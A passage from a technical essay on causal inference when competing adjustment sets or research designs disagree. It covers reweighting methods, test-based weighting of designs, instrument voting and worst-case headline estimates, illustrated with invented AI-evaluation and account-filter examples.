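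All the sets have the same estimand in the new population, so any such combination in step 6 estimates the same effect. The correction matters because the errors of flexible regressions shrink slowly as data are added. They might shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases, so a hundred times as much data would cut them only to about a third. Without the correction, errors in the weights could carry over directly into the final estimate.

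### Why the weights use only shared covariates

Suppose one of the candidate sets is valid, meaning that treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with the same values of its covariates. Every set includes the shared covariates, so all the cases in such a group get the same weight. Reweighting changes only how much each group counts, and ignorability still holds. The valid set therefore gives the true average effect in the new population. Since the weights make all the estimands equal, the other sets give that effect too, and the analyst doesn't need to know which set is valid.

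Weights based on other covariates can bias a valid design. In the earlier example of accounts with security reviews, the filter had no effect, and a plain comparison correctly found 6% harm with and without it. If an analyst counted every reviewed account twice, the harm rate would be 6.1% with the filter and 7.2% without, and the plain comparison would show a false benefit. Review is a collider, and weighting by it causes the same kind of bias as adjusting for it. For one of their simulations, Ghosh and Rothenhäusler prove that unrestricted weights would make the two adjustment sets agree on a figure that is not the average effect in the new population.

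Because of this restriction, the method does not apply when the candidate sets have no covariates in common. When they share only one or two, the analyst has few ways to change the population.

### Assumptions and precision

The central assumption is that at least one candidate set satisfies ignorability. If none does, the weights still produce a common figure, but that figure may not be the effect in any population. This agreement is not evidence for the assumption, because the analyst chose the weights to make the estimates agree.

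Overlap must also be strong enough to keep the differences in g from taking values so extreme that the averages of exp(λ·g) become infinite or a few cases get enormous weights. The differences also have to vary enough for some reweighting to cancel them out. The May 2025 version required every combination of positive and negative differences to occur in the population, which for four adjustment sets means eight combinations. The revision requires only that no weighted sum of the differences, except the one with all coefficients zero, be zero or negative for every case. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler show that a unique, finite λ cannot exist without this condition.

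Under these assumptions, and if the regressions are accurate enough, the main theorem is

√n (estimate − τᴿ) → N(0, V),

where τᴿ is the average effect in the reweighted population and V is a variance the analyst can estimate from the data. The standard error is therefore roughly √(V/n), and a hundred times as many cases make the interval a tenth as wide. V includes the uncertainty from estimating the weights, which explains the large standard error of the −10 for A and B. The earlier lower limit on a single figure's worst-case error also falls to zero, because all the estimands are equal in the new population.

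### When no population makes the designs agree

If B's results were instead −11 on chat tasks and −1 on agentic tasks, and A's were still −12 and −4, the totals would still be −8 and −6, but A would show the larger reduction on both kinds of task, by 1 point on chat and 3 on agentic. In any mix of tasks, the gap between the totals would be a weighted average of 1 and 3, so it would be at least 1 point and no reweighting could make the setups agree. The formula would also fail, because the analyst would have to minimise ½e^(−λ) + ½e^(−3λ), which keeps falling as λ grows and never reaches a minimum.

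Two designs can agree on some mix of cases only if the gap between them is positive for some kinds of case and negative for others, so two pairs of designs with the same totals can differ in whether such a mix exists. In the original example, this depends on the 2-point gap on chat tasks, where B shows more benefit. If the results are equally precise for both kinds of task, the 95% interval for this gap is 0.1 to 3.9, which only just excludes zero. If the true gap were negative, the designs would not agree on any mix.

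Ghosh and Rothenhäusler treat such a failure as a finding, because it suggests that the assumptions behind the candidate sets may be incompatible. An analyst with many sets can then look for clusters of sets that can agree and consider which cluster's assumptions are most credible. With the changed numbers for A and B, the evaluators would learn that A shows more benefit than B throughout, which might be due to something that affects every task, such as how A scores replies.

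That reading needs care because the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the cases. If B showed more benefit than A on some subset of chat tasks, dividing the chat tasks further could make agreement possible again without making the two designs' assumptions any more compatible.

### Simulations

In the May 2025 version, Ghosh and Rothenhäusler tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of three problems. In each problem, one candidate set contains X₁, the other contains X₁ and X₂, and only one is valid. X₂ is a confounder in one problem, a collider that produces M-bias in another, and a mediator in the third. The treatment affects the outcome partly through the mediator, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect.

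| Role of X₂ | Width, valid set | Width, hull | Coverage, hull | Width, reweighted | Coverage, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.395 | 2.819 | 97.5% | 1.025 | 95.5% |
| Collider | 0.351 | 1.509 | 97.4% | 0.557 | 96.1% |
| Mediator | 0.694 | 2.527 | 97.8% | 1.015 | 95.7% |

The reweighted intervals are well under half as wide as the hull. They are still wider than the interval an analyst who knew the valid set would get, and more than twice as wide in the confounder problem. The coverage column for the hull refers to the effect in the original population, while the one for the reweighted interval refers to the effect in the new population.

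The difference can be large, as the two simulations in the revised version show. In Example 1, X₁ and X₂ are both confounders. The true average effect is 1 in the original population, where X₁ has a mean of 0, and the effect rises by 1 for each unit of X₁. Reweighting moves the mean of X₁ to about 1.10, so the target effect rises to about 2.10. The two sets' estimands in the original population are 1 and about −1.3, so the agreed figure is outside their range, as it was for A and B. In one simulated dataset, the sets gave intervals of 0.81 to 1.21 and −1.85 to −1.14, and reweighting gave 0.99 to 2.13.

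In Example 2, where X₂ is a collider, reweighting lowers the target from 1 to about 0.41. In one dataset, the reweighted interval was −0.38 to 0.83, which contains the new effect and zero but not the original effect. A reader who overlooked the change of population might conclude that the data showed no clear effect, even though the valid set's interval, 0.90 to 2.02, excluded zero.

### The 401(k) application

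For a real example, Ghosh and Rothenhäusler use survey data on 9,915 US households to estimate how the availability of a 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan, affects a household's net financial assets. It's unclear which covariates to adjust for. Some economists adjust for income, arguing that workers choose jobs mainly for their pay and other features, not the savings plan. But if people who like to save choose employers that offer a 401(k), its availability may affect where they work and what they earn. Income would then be partly a result of the treatment, and adjusting for it could introduce bias. Adjusting for participation in an individual retirement account could also introduce bias, because households may change it in response to the 401(k).

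The analysis compares four nested adjustment sets:

- The smallest contains age and education.
- The next adds family size and income.
- The third adds marital status and whether the household has two earners.
- The largest adds home ownership, whether the household has a defined pension, and participation in an individual retirement account.

The reweighted interval is about 77% narrower than the full range spanned by the four separate intervals. In the May 2025 version, it was 50% narrower on this dataset.

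Only age and education appear in all four covariate sets, so the weights depend on those two alone. The new population is noticeably younger than the original, but its distributions of education and income look much the same. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler recommend publishing plots comparing the two populations, along with means and quantiles, so that readers can judge whether they still care about the new one. They argue that if the two populations look alike, the new effect may be of direct scientific interest.

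If the populations look different, the analyst can preserve particular features by adding them to the constraints. In the 401(k) data, requiring the mean and variance of age to stay the same cuts the divergence between the old and new age distributions by 37%. It raises the divergence of the whole population by 6.6%, which seems a small increase in exchange for keeping the age profile close to the original.

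Protecting more features makes it harder to get the sets to agree. Ghosh and Rothenhäusler also tried protecting the averages of all powers and products of powers of age and education up to a given order. Order 2, for example, covers the averages of age, education, their squares and their product. As the order rises, the interval gradually widens and the divergence grows, and at order 12 no solution exists. A and B share only one covariate, task type, so if the evaluators protect the chat share, it stays at 50% and the setups still disagree.

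### Whether the analyst may change the population

Statisticians often change the population when the original question is too hard to answer. When overlap is poor, many analysts drop cases whose probability of treatment is near 0 or 1. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, proposed a smoother alternative called overlap weighting, which weights each case in proportion to its probability of being in the opposite group. Suppose a company gives a filter to 50% of one kind of account and 98% of another. Under overlap weighting, an average account of the first kind counts about 13 times as much as one of the second. Within a broad class of weights, overlap weights give the estimate with the lowest variance in large samples.

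Ghosh and Rothenhäusler defend their method by comparing it to trimming and overlap weighting, which deal with poor overlap by moving to a population where precise inference is possible. Their method makes the same kind of move to deal with uncertainty about the adjustment set. They also point to the local average treatment effect, which is widely used even though it applies only to people whose treatment status changes with some outside influence, such as a lottery. *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability* (2020) acknowledges that overlap weights move "the goalpost", but defends the move because it improves internal validity. It adds that many studies already do something similar when they discard people who have no good match.

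The analogy with overlap weights is imperfect. The population they favour is meaningful in itself because it consists mostly of cases that could realistically have been treated or left untreated, and those may be the cases for which a doctor or a company most needs advice. An analyst can also identify that population without looking at the outcomes, whereas Ghosh and Rothenhäusler's weights depend on the outcomes, through the contrasts, and on the list of candidate sets. Adding a fifth set to the 401(k) analysis could change the weights and the target population even if the households stayed the same.

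Overlap weighting has a milder version of this problem when analysts are choosing among several adjustment sets. Each set implies different probabilities of treatment, and therefore different weights and a different population. *Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) concludes that statisticians must fix one reference set of probabilities, such as those based on all pretreatment covariates, before they can compare the precision of the adjustment sets. With specification-robust weights, all the sets share one population, but nobody can say what it is before analysing the results.

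The main objection is that the new population may not be the one the decision is about. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) warns that changing the population to improve overlap moves the analysis away from the quantity of scientific interest, and the warning applies at least as much to changing it to produce agreement. If nine-tenths of deployment is agentic, as in the earlier example, the original test mix already had too much chat, and the reweighted mix has even more. The setups give conflicting results on whether the training helps in that deployment, and the developer can learn very little about that from an agreed effect of −10 on mostly chat tasks.

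*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) argues that analysts can still target the effect on the original population when overlap is poor. They estimate the effect where overlap holds and use the lowest and highest possible outcomes to bound it elsewhere. Suppose a filter reduces harm by 2 percentage points on 95% of accounts, and the company always filters the other 5%, which have an 8% harm rate. Without the filter, the harm rate on those accounts could have been between 0 and 100%, so the filter's effect on them is between −92 and +8 points. Over all accounts, the effect is between −6.5 and −1.5 points. This interval is 5 points wide because 5% of accounts have no comparison, but it applies to the original population and still shows that the filter reduces harm.

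These bounds assume that the adjustment set is valid, so they cannot directly replace Ghosh and Rothenhäusler's method. But they show that poor overlap, the problem behind the analogy, does not always force an analyst to change the target population. With competing adjustment sets, the analyst can similarly keep the original population and report the range of estimates, though this can be much less informative.

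Changing the population makes more sense for someone who can choose it. In the May 2025 version, Ghosh and Rothenhäusler suggest using the weights from a pilot sample to decide where to collect more data, for example by finding the groups of customers for whom the candidate analyses of an online advertisement agree. A developer might have a similar reason to care about the 75% mix if it could restrict a model's first release to mostly chat use, but not if it had already settled on an agentic product.

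### How far the effect can move

Ghosh and Rothenhäusler give an upper limit on how much the change of population can alter the true effect. Let τ be the effect in the original population, τᴿ the effect in the new one, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Then

|τᴿ − τ| ≤ σ√(2D),

where σ reflects how much the effect varies across the shared covariates according to the valid design. (Formally, it is the design's sub-Gaussian parameter, which limits how often extreme values occur.) If the effect is the same for everyone, σ is zero and reweighting does not change it. In Example 1 of the revised simulations, σ is 1 and the limit is about 1.10, which is exactly how far the effect moves.

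For A and B, D is about 0.131. Under A, the effects on the two kinds of task differ by 8 points, so σ is 4 and the limit is 2.05 points. The actual move, from −8 to −10, is 2 points. Under B, the effects differ by 16 points, so σ is 8 and the limit is 4.09 points. The actual move, from −6 to −10, is 4 points.

The evaluators do not know which setup is valid, so they have to use the larger limit. They can then infer from the −10 only that the effect in the original mix is between −14.1 and −5.9, which is much less informative than the original pair of estimates, −8 and −6. The limit is therefore useful as a warning about how much the new figure might differ from the old one, but not as a way to recover the original effect.

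Moving to the population where the designs agree changes the effect little when the average gap between the designs is small compared with how much the gap varies across kinds of cases. Suppose B had found −15.8 on chat tasks and +0.2 on agentic ones. Its total would have been −7.8, close to A's −8, although the setups would still have differed by about 4 points on each kind of task. In a population with 52.5% chat tasks, they would have agreed on an effect of −8.2, which is within half a point of both original totals. With the actual results, the totals are 2 points apart, and the agreed figure is 2 points from A's and 4 from B's.

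## The case for weighting designs by tests of their validity

An analyst can report the full range of estimates, or move to a population where the designs agree, without finding out which design is right. Sometimes, though, the data contain evidence about which one is. Ignorability can't be tested without additional assumptions, but an analyst willing to make a few can find evidence in the data that an adjustment set is wrong. *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling, 2026) uses this evidence to weight the designs, so that a design counts for less the more clearly it fails a test.

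### How a wrong adjustment set shows up in the data

The filter in the first invented example lowers the rate of harmful runs by 2 percentage points, but appears to raise it by 2.2 if the analyst ignores whether an account does hazardous work. Suppose a random half of each type of account signed up through a form with the filter already ticked. Among hazardous accounts, 90% of those with the pre-ticked form use the filter, compared with 70% of those with a plain form. Among ordinary accounts, the shares are 30% and 10%. The form affects harm only by changing who uses the filter.

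| Accounts with the filter | Pre-ticked form | Plain form |
|---|---|---|
| Share doing hazardous work | 75% | 87.5% |
| Harm rate, all | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Harm rate, hazardous | 8% | 8% |
| Harm rate, ordinary | 1% | 1% |

An account that has the filter despite a plain form is more likely to be hazardous. So among filtered accounts, the form predicts harm, but it no longer does once the analyst holds the type of work fixed. An analyst could tell from the second row that the unadjusted comparison leaves something out, even without knowing how large the filter's effect is.

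The form is an anchor variable, meaning it comes before the treatment and influences it. The test is whether the anchor still predicts the outcome among cases with the same treatment and the same values of the adjustment set. This test can also detect colliders. In the security review example, the same form would predict harm among reviewed accounts but not in the unadjusted records, where the comparison was correct.

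To conclude that a set is valid because it passes, the analyst must know that the anchor and covariates come before the treatment and that the treatment comes before the outcome. The method also assumes that the anchor affects the treatment and the treatment affects the outcome. Finally, the analyst must assume faithfulness, which means that if two variables look unrelated in the data, no open causal path connects them. A drug that raised blood pressure by one route and lowered it equally by another would violate this assumption, because it would look unrelated to blood pressure.

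### Turning test results into weights

For each design k, let ψₖ be its estimand and βₖ a number that is zero when the design passes its test. For an adjustment set, βₖ can be the log odds ratio between the anchor and the outcome, with the treatment and the set held fixed. In a finite sample no estimate of βₖ is exactly zero, so the analyst cannot simply average the designs with βₖ = 0 and drop the rest. If the analyst instead keeps the designs that pass a significance test, and then computes an interval from the same data without accounting for the selection, the interval can be too narrow.

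Bhattacharya and colleagues avoid a hard cut-off by weighting each design with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function of βₖ:

wₖ = exp(−(βₖ/a)²) / Σⱼ exp(−(βⱼ/a)²), and ψ = Σₖ wₖψₖ.

The bandwidth a determines how large a violation has to be before a design loses most of its weight. In the filter example, β for the unadjusted comparison is about −0.14 among filtered accounts and −0.21 among the others. If we use −0.18 as a single figure and set a to 0.1, the kernel is exp(−3.24), or about 0.04, compared with 1 for the correct set. The unadjusted comparison then gets 4% of the weight. The combined estimate is −1.8, close to the true −2, whereas a plain average would be +0.1.

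The main theorem limits how far the combined figure can be from the true effect θ:

|ψ − θ| ≤ (largest bias of any design) / (1 + D),

where D is the sum of the correct designs' kernels divided by the sum of the incorrect designs' kernels. The reasoning is short. Correct designs add no bias, and the incorrect ones add at most the largest bias times their share of the weight, which is 1/(1 + D). If at least one correct design has β = 0, then D is at least exp(ε²/a²)/m, where m is the number of incorrect designs and ε is the smallest violation among them, ignoring sign.

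The paper's example has one correct design and two incorrect ones, with a bandwidth of 0.1 and a weakest violation, ε, of 0.2. Then exp(4)/2 is 27.3, so the remaining bias is at most 1/28.3 of the largest bias (the paper rounds the factor to 30). This protection weakens quickly for violations smaller than the bandwidth. If ε were 0.05, the guaranteed factor would be only 1.6.

These calculations use the true values of β, but the analyst has to estimate them. With 1,000 accounts and one run from each, the standard error of β in the filter example would be about 0.28, which is larger than the violation, so the weights would be mostly noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.06 would take about 21,000 accounts.

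A smaller bandwidth separates the designs more sharply but makes the weights more sensitive to sampling error. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend one that shrinks slowly as data accumulate, such as n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 cases. If the bandwidth shrank faster than n^(−1/2), nearly all the weight would go to whichever passing design happened to have the β estimate closest to zero. At the recommended rate, the designs that pass end up with equal weights regardless of their precision, unlike in a precision-weighted average.

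### Simulations and the Framingham data

The first set of simulations has three covariates that belong in the adjustment set and two colliders that produce M-bias. The candidate sets contain three, four or all five covariates, so two of the three sets are wrong. Over 200 simulated datasets, the average combined estimate approached the true effect when the weakest violation was 0.71 and when it was 0.36, although it needed more data at 0.36. With 5,000 cases, the 95% intervals reached their intended coverage at both strengths.

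The method can also combine designs that are not adjustment sets. One uses an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment, shares no hidden causes with the outcome and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The sign-up form qualifies. Accounts with the pre-ticked form have a harm rate of 5.3%, compared with 5.7% for the others, and the pre-ticked form raises filter use by 20 percentage points. The estimated effect of the filter is therefore −0.4/0.2, or −2 percentage points. Another is the front-door design, which allows hidden confounding of treatment and outcome but requires the whole effect to pass through a measured intermediate variable whose links to both are unconfounded.

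In simulations where a hidden confounder biased the estimates from ordinary adjustment, the intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time when the instrument and front-door designs were both valid, and 93% of the time when only the front-door design was.

Bhattacharya and colleagues then applied the method to data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, to estimate how above-average blood glucose changes the probability of coronary heart disease. They adjusted only for sex, to make the ordinary adjustment doubtful. Education was both the anchor and the candidate instrument, and hypertension was the intermediate variable.

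| Design | Estimate | 95% interval | β | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for sex | 0.086 | 0.048 to 0.115 | −0.04 | 0.45 |
| Front-door | 0.011 | 0.006 to 0.016 | −0.02 | 0.55 |
| Instrument | −3.12 | −14.7 to 11.09 | −0.41 | about 0 |
| Combined | 0.044 | 0.026 to 0.062 | | |

The combined estimate is an increase of 4.4 percentage points. The method rightly discarded the instrument, but this was an easy case because the instrument's estimate was a fall in probability of 3.12, and a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

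The other two designs are harder to reconcile. Their estimates differ by 0.075, almost four times the largest standard error that difference could have, so at least one of them is wrong. The two designs score about the same on the tests, and the combined interval contains neither estimate. If either design is exactly right, the combined estimate of 0.044 is far too high or far too low. When Bhattacharya and colleagues adjusted for more confounders, such as age, the adjustment design received more weight and its estimate fell to about 0.05. This suggests that the original estimate of 0.086 was too high, even though it had received 45% of the weight.

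### Voting among designs

Researchers with many possible instruments can also find the valid ones by checking which give similar estimates. Geneticists often use genetic variants as instruments. To study how body mass affects health, for example, they use variants that raise body mass. A variant is invalid if it also affects health in some other way, and biologists seldom know enough to rule that out.

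Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Instrumental Variables Estimation With Some Invalid Instruments*, proved that the data determine the effect if fewer than half the instruments are invalid, even if nobody knows which. This condition is called the majority rule. If two values of the effect were both possible, each would make more than half the instruments valid, so at least one instrument would be valid under both. A valid instrument implies only one value, so the two must be the same. Under the majority rule, the median of the instruments' estimates converges to the true effect.

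In their example, four instruments imply effects of 1, 1, 1 and 2. Without the rule, the data fit both an effect of 1, if the first three instruments are valid, and an effect of 2, if only the fourth is valid.

*Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2016) relaxed the requirement to a plurality rule, under which the valid instruments need only outnumber any group of invalid ones that give the same wrong answer. Each instrument gets a "vote" from every instrument whose estimate is close to its own, allowing for sampling error, and the analyst keeps the instruments with the most votes.

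The same rules could apply to any collection of designs. Suppose the true effect of safety training is −5 and five evaluation setups, with unlimited data, give −9, −8, −7, −5 and −5. The median is −7, which is wrong because most of the setups are invalid. But the three invalid setups disagree with one another, so a plurality vote gives the correct answer, −5.

Suppose the three wrong setups all use a scorer that reads only the model's first reply, and all give −8. The median and the plurality vote are then both −8, and the evaluator cannot tell from the results that this is wrong. Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments* that one can sometimes refute the majority rule by finding that no cluster contains more than half the instruments, but here the three wrong setups form such a cluster. Voting depends on wrong designs erring in different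 ways, which they often don't do when they share parts.

Estimates can still conflict depending on the voting method chosen. The 2024 review applied about a dozen methods that tolerate invalid instruments to data on ten genetic variants in 292,757 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The estimated effect of one unit of body mass index on systolic blood pressure was around 0.68 in one cluster of methods and around 0.40 in the other, although the intervals overlapped. Three methods that identify invalid variants also differed, rejecting one, two and three of the ten.

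The review also describes a more cautious procedure that combines testing with reporting a range. The investigator states a minimum number of valid instruments, finds every group of that size whose members pass a test of agreement, and reports the union of those groups' intervals. The interval for blood pressure ran from −0.80 to 1.27 when at least six of the ten variants were assumed valid.

### Using several environments

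Data from several places can partly serve as an anchor. Suppose the filter company also operates in a second country, where 20% of accounts are hazardous, compared with 50% in the first, and staff assign the filter in the same way. The harm rate among filtered accounts is 6.6% in the first country and 4.5% in the second. In both countries, however, the rate is 8% for filtered accounts that are hazardous and 1% for those that are not. A relationship that changes between countries suggests that the analyst has left something out.

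De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments*, search for covariates that make the average treatment or the average outcome stable across environments. The records must include every direct cause of the treatment or every direct cause of the outcome, and the average of the variable whose causes are recorded must, given those causes, be the same in every environment. The method also requires overlap and no mediators among the covariates, but the analyst doesn't need to know the causal diagram or name an anchor.

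The environments must differ enough to expose every wrong set. If both countries had the same mix of work, the harm rate among filtered accounts would be 6.6% in each, and the unadjusted comparison would pass the test. Two environments may be enough, or the number needed may grow with the number of variables, depending on how the environments differ.

### Testing for no effect with one valid design

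An analyst who doesn't know which designs are valid may still be able to test whether the intervention has any effect. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (Yang, Lee and Westling, 2023) presents a test that requires only that at least one design is valid. If the true effect is zero, that design's estimand is zero, and so is the product of all the estimands. The test therefore multiplies the estimates and checks whether the product differs from zero. The other designs can share sources of bias.

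For two independent estimates with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the test statistic is

T = ψ₁ψ₂ / √(ψ₂²s₁² + ψ₁²s₂²).

The totals for setups A and B are −8 and −6, which give a T of 9.4, far beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. So if either setup is valid, the training has some effect. On agentic tasks, A gives −4 and B gives +2, so T is −2.3 if each setup is equally precise on both kinds of task. The test again rejects "no effect", but the sign of T doesn't show whether the training helps or harms.

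Yang and colleagues used the Framingham data to test whether smoking changes blood glucose. The instrument design gave a large and highly significant reduction, while ordinary adjustment and the front-door design showed no significant effect. The joint test showed no significant effect either (p = 0.68), despite the instrument design's result.

The product test can be very conservative. It rejects "no effect" too rarely when two or more designs correctly give zero, and it has little power when an invalid design gives zero despite a real effect. In a study of Catholic schooling and later income, each of three designs rejected "no effect" at the 1% level, but the joint p-value was 0.095. Yang and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the estimates. A simpler rule, which also needs just one valid design, is to reject "no effect" only if none of the 95% intervals contains zero.

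### Wrong designs that pass

The main objection to test-based weights is that a wrong design keeps its weight if the available tests cannot detect its fault. In the example with five setups, three share a bad scorer and give −8, while the other two correctly give −5. If some test measured the fault as a violation of 0.2, a bandwidth of 0.1 would give a combined estimate of −5.1, much better than the vote. What might serve as such a test for an AI evaluation is a separate problem. If no test detects the fault, all five setups get equal weights and the estimate is −6.8, the plain average.

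A test can also mislead. Suppose the pre-ticked form went mostly to customers in a region where the odds of harm are about a fifth higher for other reasons. This would roughly cancel the association that made the unadjusted comparison fail the test, so that comparison would now pass. Adjusting for type of work would still give a nearly correct estimate, about −1.7, but that design would now fail because the region links the form to harm. The unadjusted comparison would wrongly get about 96% of the weight, and a filter that removes 2 points of harm would appear to add about 2.

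The faithfulness assumption rules out exact cancellation of this kind. Bhattacharya and colleagues concede that near-cancellation can be fairly common and can leave a large bias. They also acknowledge that a correct design can fail its test because the data cannot confirm it, so a low weight does not show that a design is wrong.

They expect an analyst to notice when no design is both correct and testable, because all the kernels will be close to zero and the estimate will become unstable. This warning is unreliable because the weights add up to 1 however small the kernels are, and the paper's numerical technique for stabilizing the division removes the instability. If three wrong designs have violations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the bandwidth is 0.1, the first gets more than 99.9% of the weight. Readers need to see the β estimates as well as the weights.

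The front-door design's weight of 0.55 in the Framingham analysis depends on the bandwidth as well as the evidence about each design, so it is not a 55% chance that the design is valid. With the same β estimates and a bandwidth of 0.02, the weight would be 0.95 and the combined estimate would drop from 0.044 to about 0.015.

Hu and van der Pas (2025), in *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs*, show how to calculate the probability that an adjustment set is valid. They assume that the analyst knows which variables are directly linked but not the direction of each link. They start with a prior distribution over the possible orderings of the variables, update it with the data, and add up the probabilities of all the causal diagrams in which the set is valid. The result depends on the prior and the assumed links, so an analyst has to state both to calculate it.

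## The case for a compromise figure reported with its cost

Weighting designs by test results works only if some test can detect a design's flaws. Even without such a test, a developer may have to put a single number in a safety report. Many analysts would use a precision-weighted average, which gives more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors. In *Headline Estimation with Multiple Research Designs*, Vilfort (2026) proposes a different average, together with a measure of how badly the designs conflict.

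### When precision weighting is justified

A precision-weighted average gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is its standard error. For A this is 1/0.3², or 11.1, and for B it is 1/0.6², or 2.8. A gets 80% of the weight, so the average is −7.6. Its standard error is 0.27, lower than either team's, and its 95% interval is −8.1 to −7.1.

If both setups are valid for the same target effect, any weights that add up to 1 give the right answer on average, and the weights used here give the smallest variance if the estimates are independent. If the estimates are correlated, the best weights also depend on the correlation and can be negative. For example, if the sampling errors of A and B had a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the teams shared most of their runs, the weights would be 1.33 and −0.33, and the weighted average would be −8.7, outside the range of the two estimates.

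But the 2-point gap between A and B is about three standard errors wide, so they probably don't estimate the same quantity. García Meixide and Ríos Insua show how badly precision weighting can mislead in that case. In their example, two equally common groups of patients have treatment effects of 0 and 2, so the population average is 1. The estimates for the two groups are unbiased, with variances of 0.01 and 1. Precision weighting gives the first group 99% of the weight, so the pooled estimate averages about 0.02. Its standard error is only 0.1, so a typical 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.2 and miss the population average. The error comes from reading the pooled figure as the population effect, not from either group's estimate.

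*Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta-analysis* mentions a defence of the method, which is that the pooled figure can be interpreted as a weighted average of the studies' own effects, without assuming that those effects are equal. This is correct if the standard errors are accurate, but the weights still need a justification. A gets 80% of the weight because its estimate is less noisy, which has nothing to do with how closely its tasks resemble deployment.

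The standard errors may also be wrong. Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* that standard errors depend on the researcher's choices, such as whether to treat pupils in the same class as independent. If researchers make these choices partly to get significant results, a biased estimate can also look unusually precise and get too much weight. Irsova and colleagues found that a plain unweighted mean sometimes did better than widely used bias corrections. An evaluator could understate the standard error by counting 50 runs of one task as runs of 50 different tasks. If A's standard error were really 0.6, the precision-weighted average would be −7 instead of −7.6.

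### Random effects and model averaging

Two common alternatives allow for differences between designs. *Correction for bias in meta‐analysis of little‐replicated studies* describes a random-effects model, in which each study has its own effect, drawn from a normal distribution around a global average. Each study is weighted by 1/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is its sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the effects between studies. A standard estimate of τ² from the gap between A and B is about 1.8, much larger than either sampling variance, so the two setups get almost equal weight. The average is −7.1, with an interval of −9.0 to −5.1.

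That interval includes both estimates, although two setups are far too few to estimate τ² well. A larger problem is that the model's global average equals the deployment effect only if the designs' errors average zero. García Meixide and Ríos Insua stress that this assumption must be justified by knowledge of the designs, not by the model's fit. If both setups use tasks on which training works unusually well, their average will overstate the benefit too.

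Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the designs is correct and gives each a probability. With 50% on each of A and B, the average is −7, and the distribution has one peak near −8 and another near −6. With 90% on A the average is −7.8, and with 90% on B it is −6.2. In many applications, analysts can use the data to update these probabilities, because some models predict the observations better than others. But the test results for A and B do not show which setup matches deployment, so the average depends on the probabilities the analyst started with.

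### Choosing a figure for the worst case

Vilfort still assumes that one design is valid, but lets the analyst choose a class of priors instead of a single prior. Each prior gives the probability that each design is the valid one, and the widest class ranges from certainty in A to certainty in B. For each figure the analyst might report, the analyst finds the largest expected loss under any prior in the class, called the worst-case posterior risk. The headline estimate is the figure with the smallest such risk.

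For two designs with estimates Y₁ and Y₂ and standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the derivation is short:

1. If design k is valid and the analyst had no prior information about the size of the effect, the target effect has a normal distribution with mean Yₖ and standard deviation σₖ. Reporting a figure a then has an expected squared error of (Yₖ − a)² + σₖ².
2. Someone who knew that design k was valid would report Yₖ and have an expected squared error of σₖ². Dividing by this gives the risk, Rₖ(a) = 1 + (Yₖ − a)²/σₖ².
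3. Any prior gives a weighted average of R₁ and R₂. With no restriction on the prior, the worst case puts all the probability on the design with the larger risk.
4. Moving a from Y₁ towards Y₂ raises R₁ and lowers R₂, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. At that point, a is the same number of standard errors, c, from both estimates.
5. The distances cσ₁ and cσ₂ must add up to the gap between the estimates. Therefore

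c = |Y₁ − Y₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂), and a = (Y₁/σ₁ + Y₂/σ₂) / (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂).

The weights are proportional to 1/σ, so the more precise design counts for more, but by less than under precision weighting, which uses 1/σ². A gets two-thirds of the weight and B gets one-third, for a headline figure of −7.33. The value of c is 2/0.9, or about 2.2.

| Figure reported | Standard errors from A | Standard errors from B | Worst-case risk |
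|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (A's estimate) | 0 | 3.3 | 12.1 |
| −7.6 (precision-weighted) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| −7.33 (headline) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| −7 (midpoint) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 12.1 |
| −6 (B's estimate) | 6.7 | 0 | 45.4 |

The midpoint has the smallest worst-case error in percentage points, but here it does no better than A's estimate because the loss measures error in units of standard errors. Vilfort chose this scale so that an analyst who knew which design was valid would face the same risk whichever it was, and so that a very imprecise design would not dominate the result. A developer might reasonably care more about percentage points of harm. The framework allows other scales, and with ordinary squared error the headline figure for A and B would be −6.93, close to the midpoint.

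### What the cost measures

Vilfort calls c the reconciliation cost. If the analyst draws an interval around each estimate and extends every interval by the same number of standard errors each way, c is the number at which all the intervals first share a point. That point is the headline figure. Ordinary 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard errors each way, so Vilfort uses a cost of 2, or a risk of 5, as a benchmark above which the designs do not support one common figure.

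With two designs, the best compromise by this criterion falls outside both 95% intervals whenever its cost is above 1.96. The cost for A and B is just above 1.96. Their compromise, the headline figure of −7.33, lies in the narrow gap between A's interval, which ends at −7.4, and B's, which begins at −7.2, so neither design supports it at the 95% level.

A cost below 2 is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. If B's estimate had been −6.3, the cost would have been 1.9, but the gap between the estimates would still have been 2.5 times its standard error. The cost is the gap divided by σ₁ + σ₂, which is always larger than the standard error of the difference between two independent estimates. It also doesn't account for any correlation between them, which matters when two designs use the same data.

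A headline figure can hide a disagreement about the direction of the effect. If each setup is equally precise on both kinds of task, the agentic results of −4 and +2 give a headline figure of −2, and only the cost of 4.7 shows that the results conflict.

### Favouring one design

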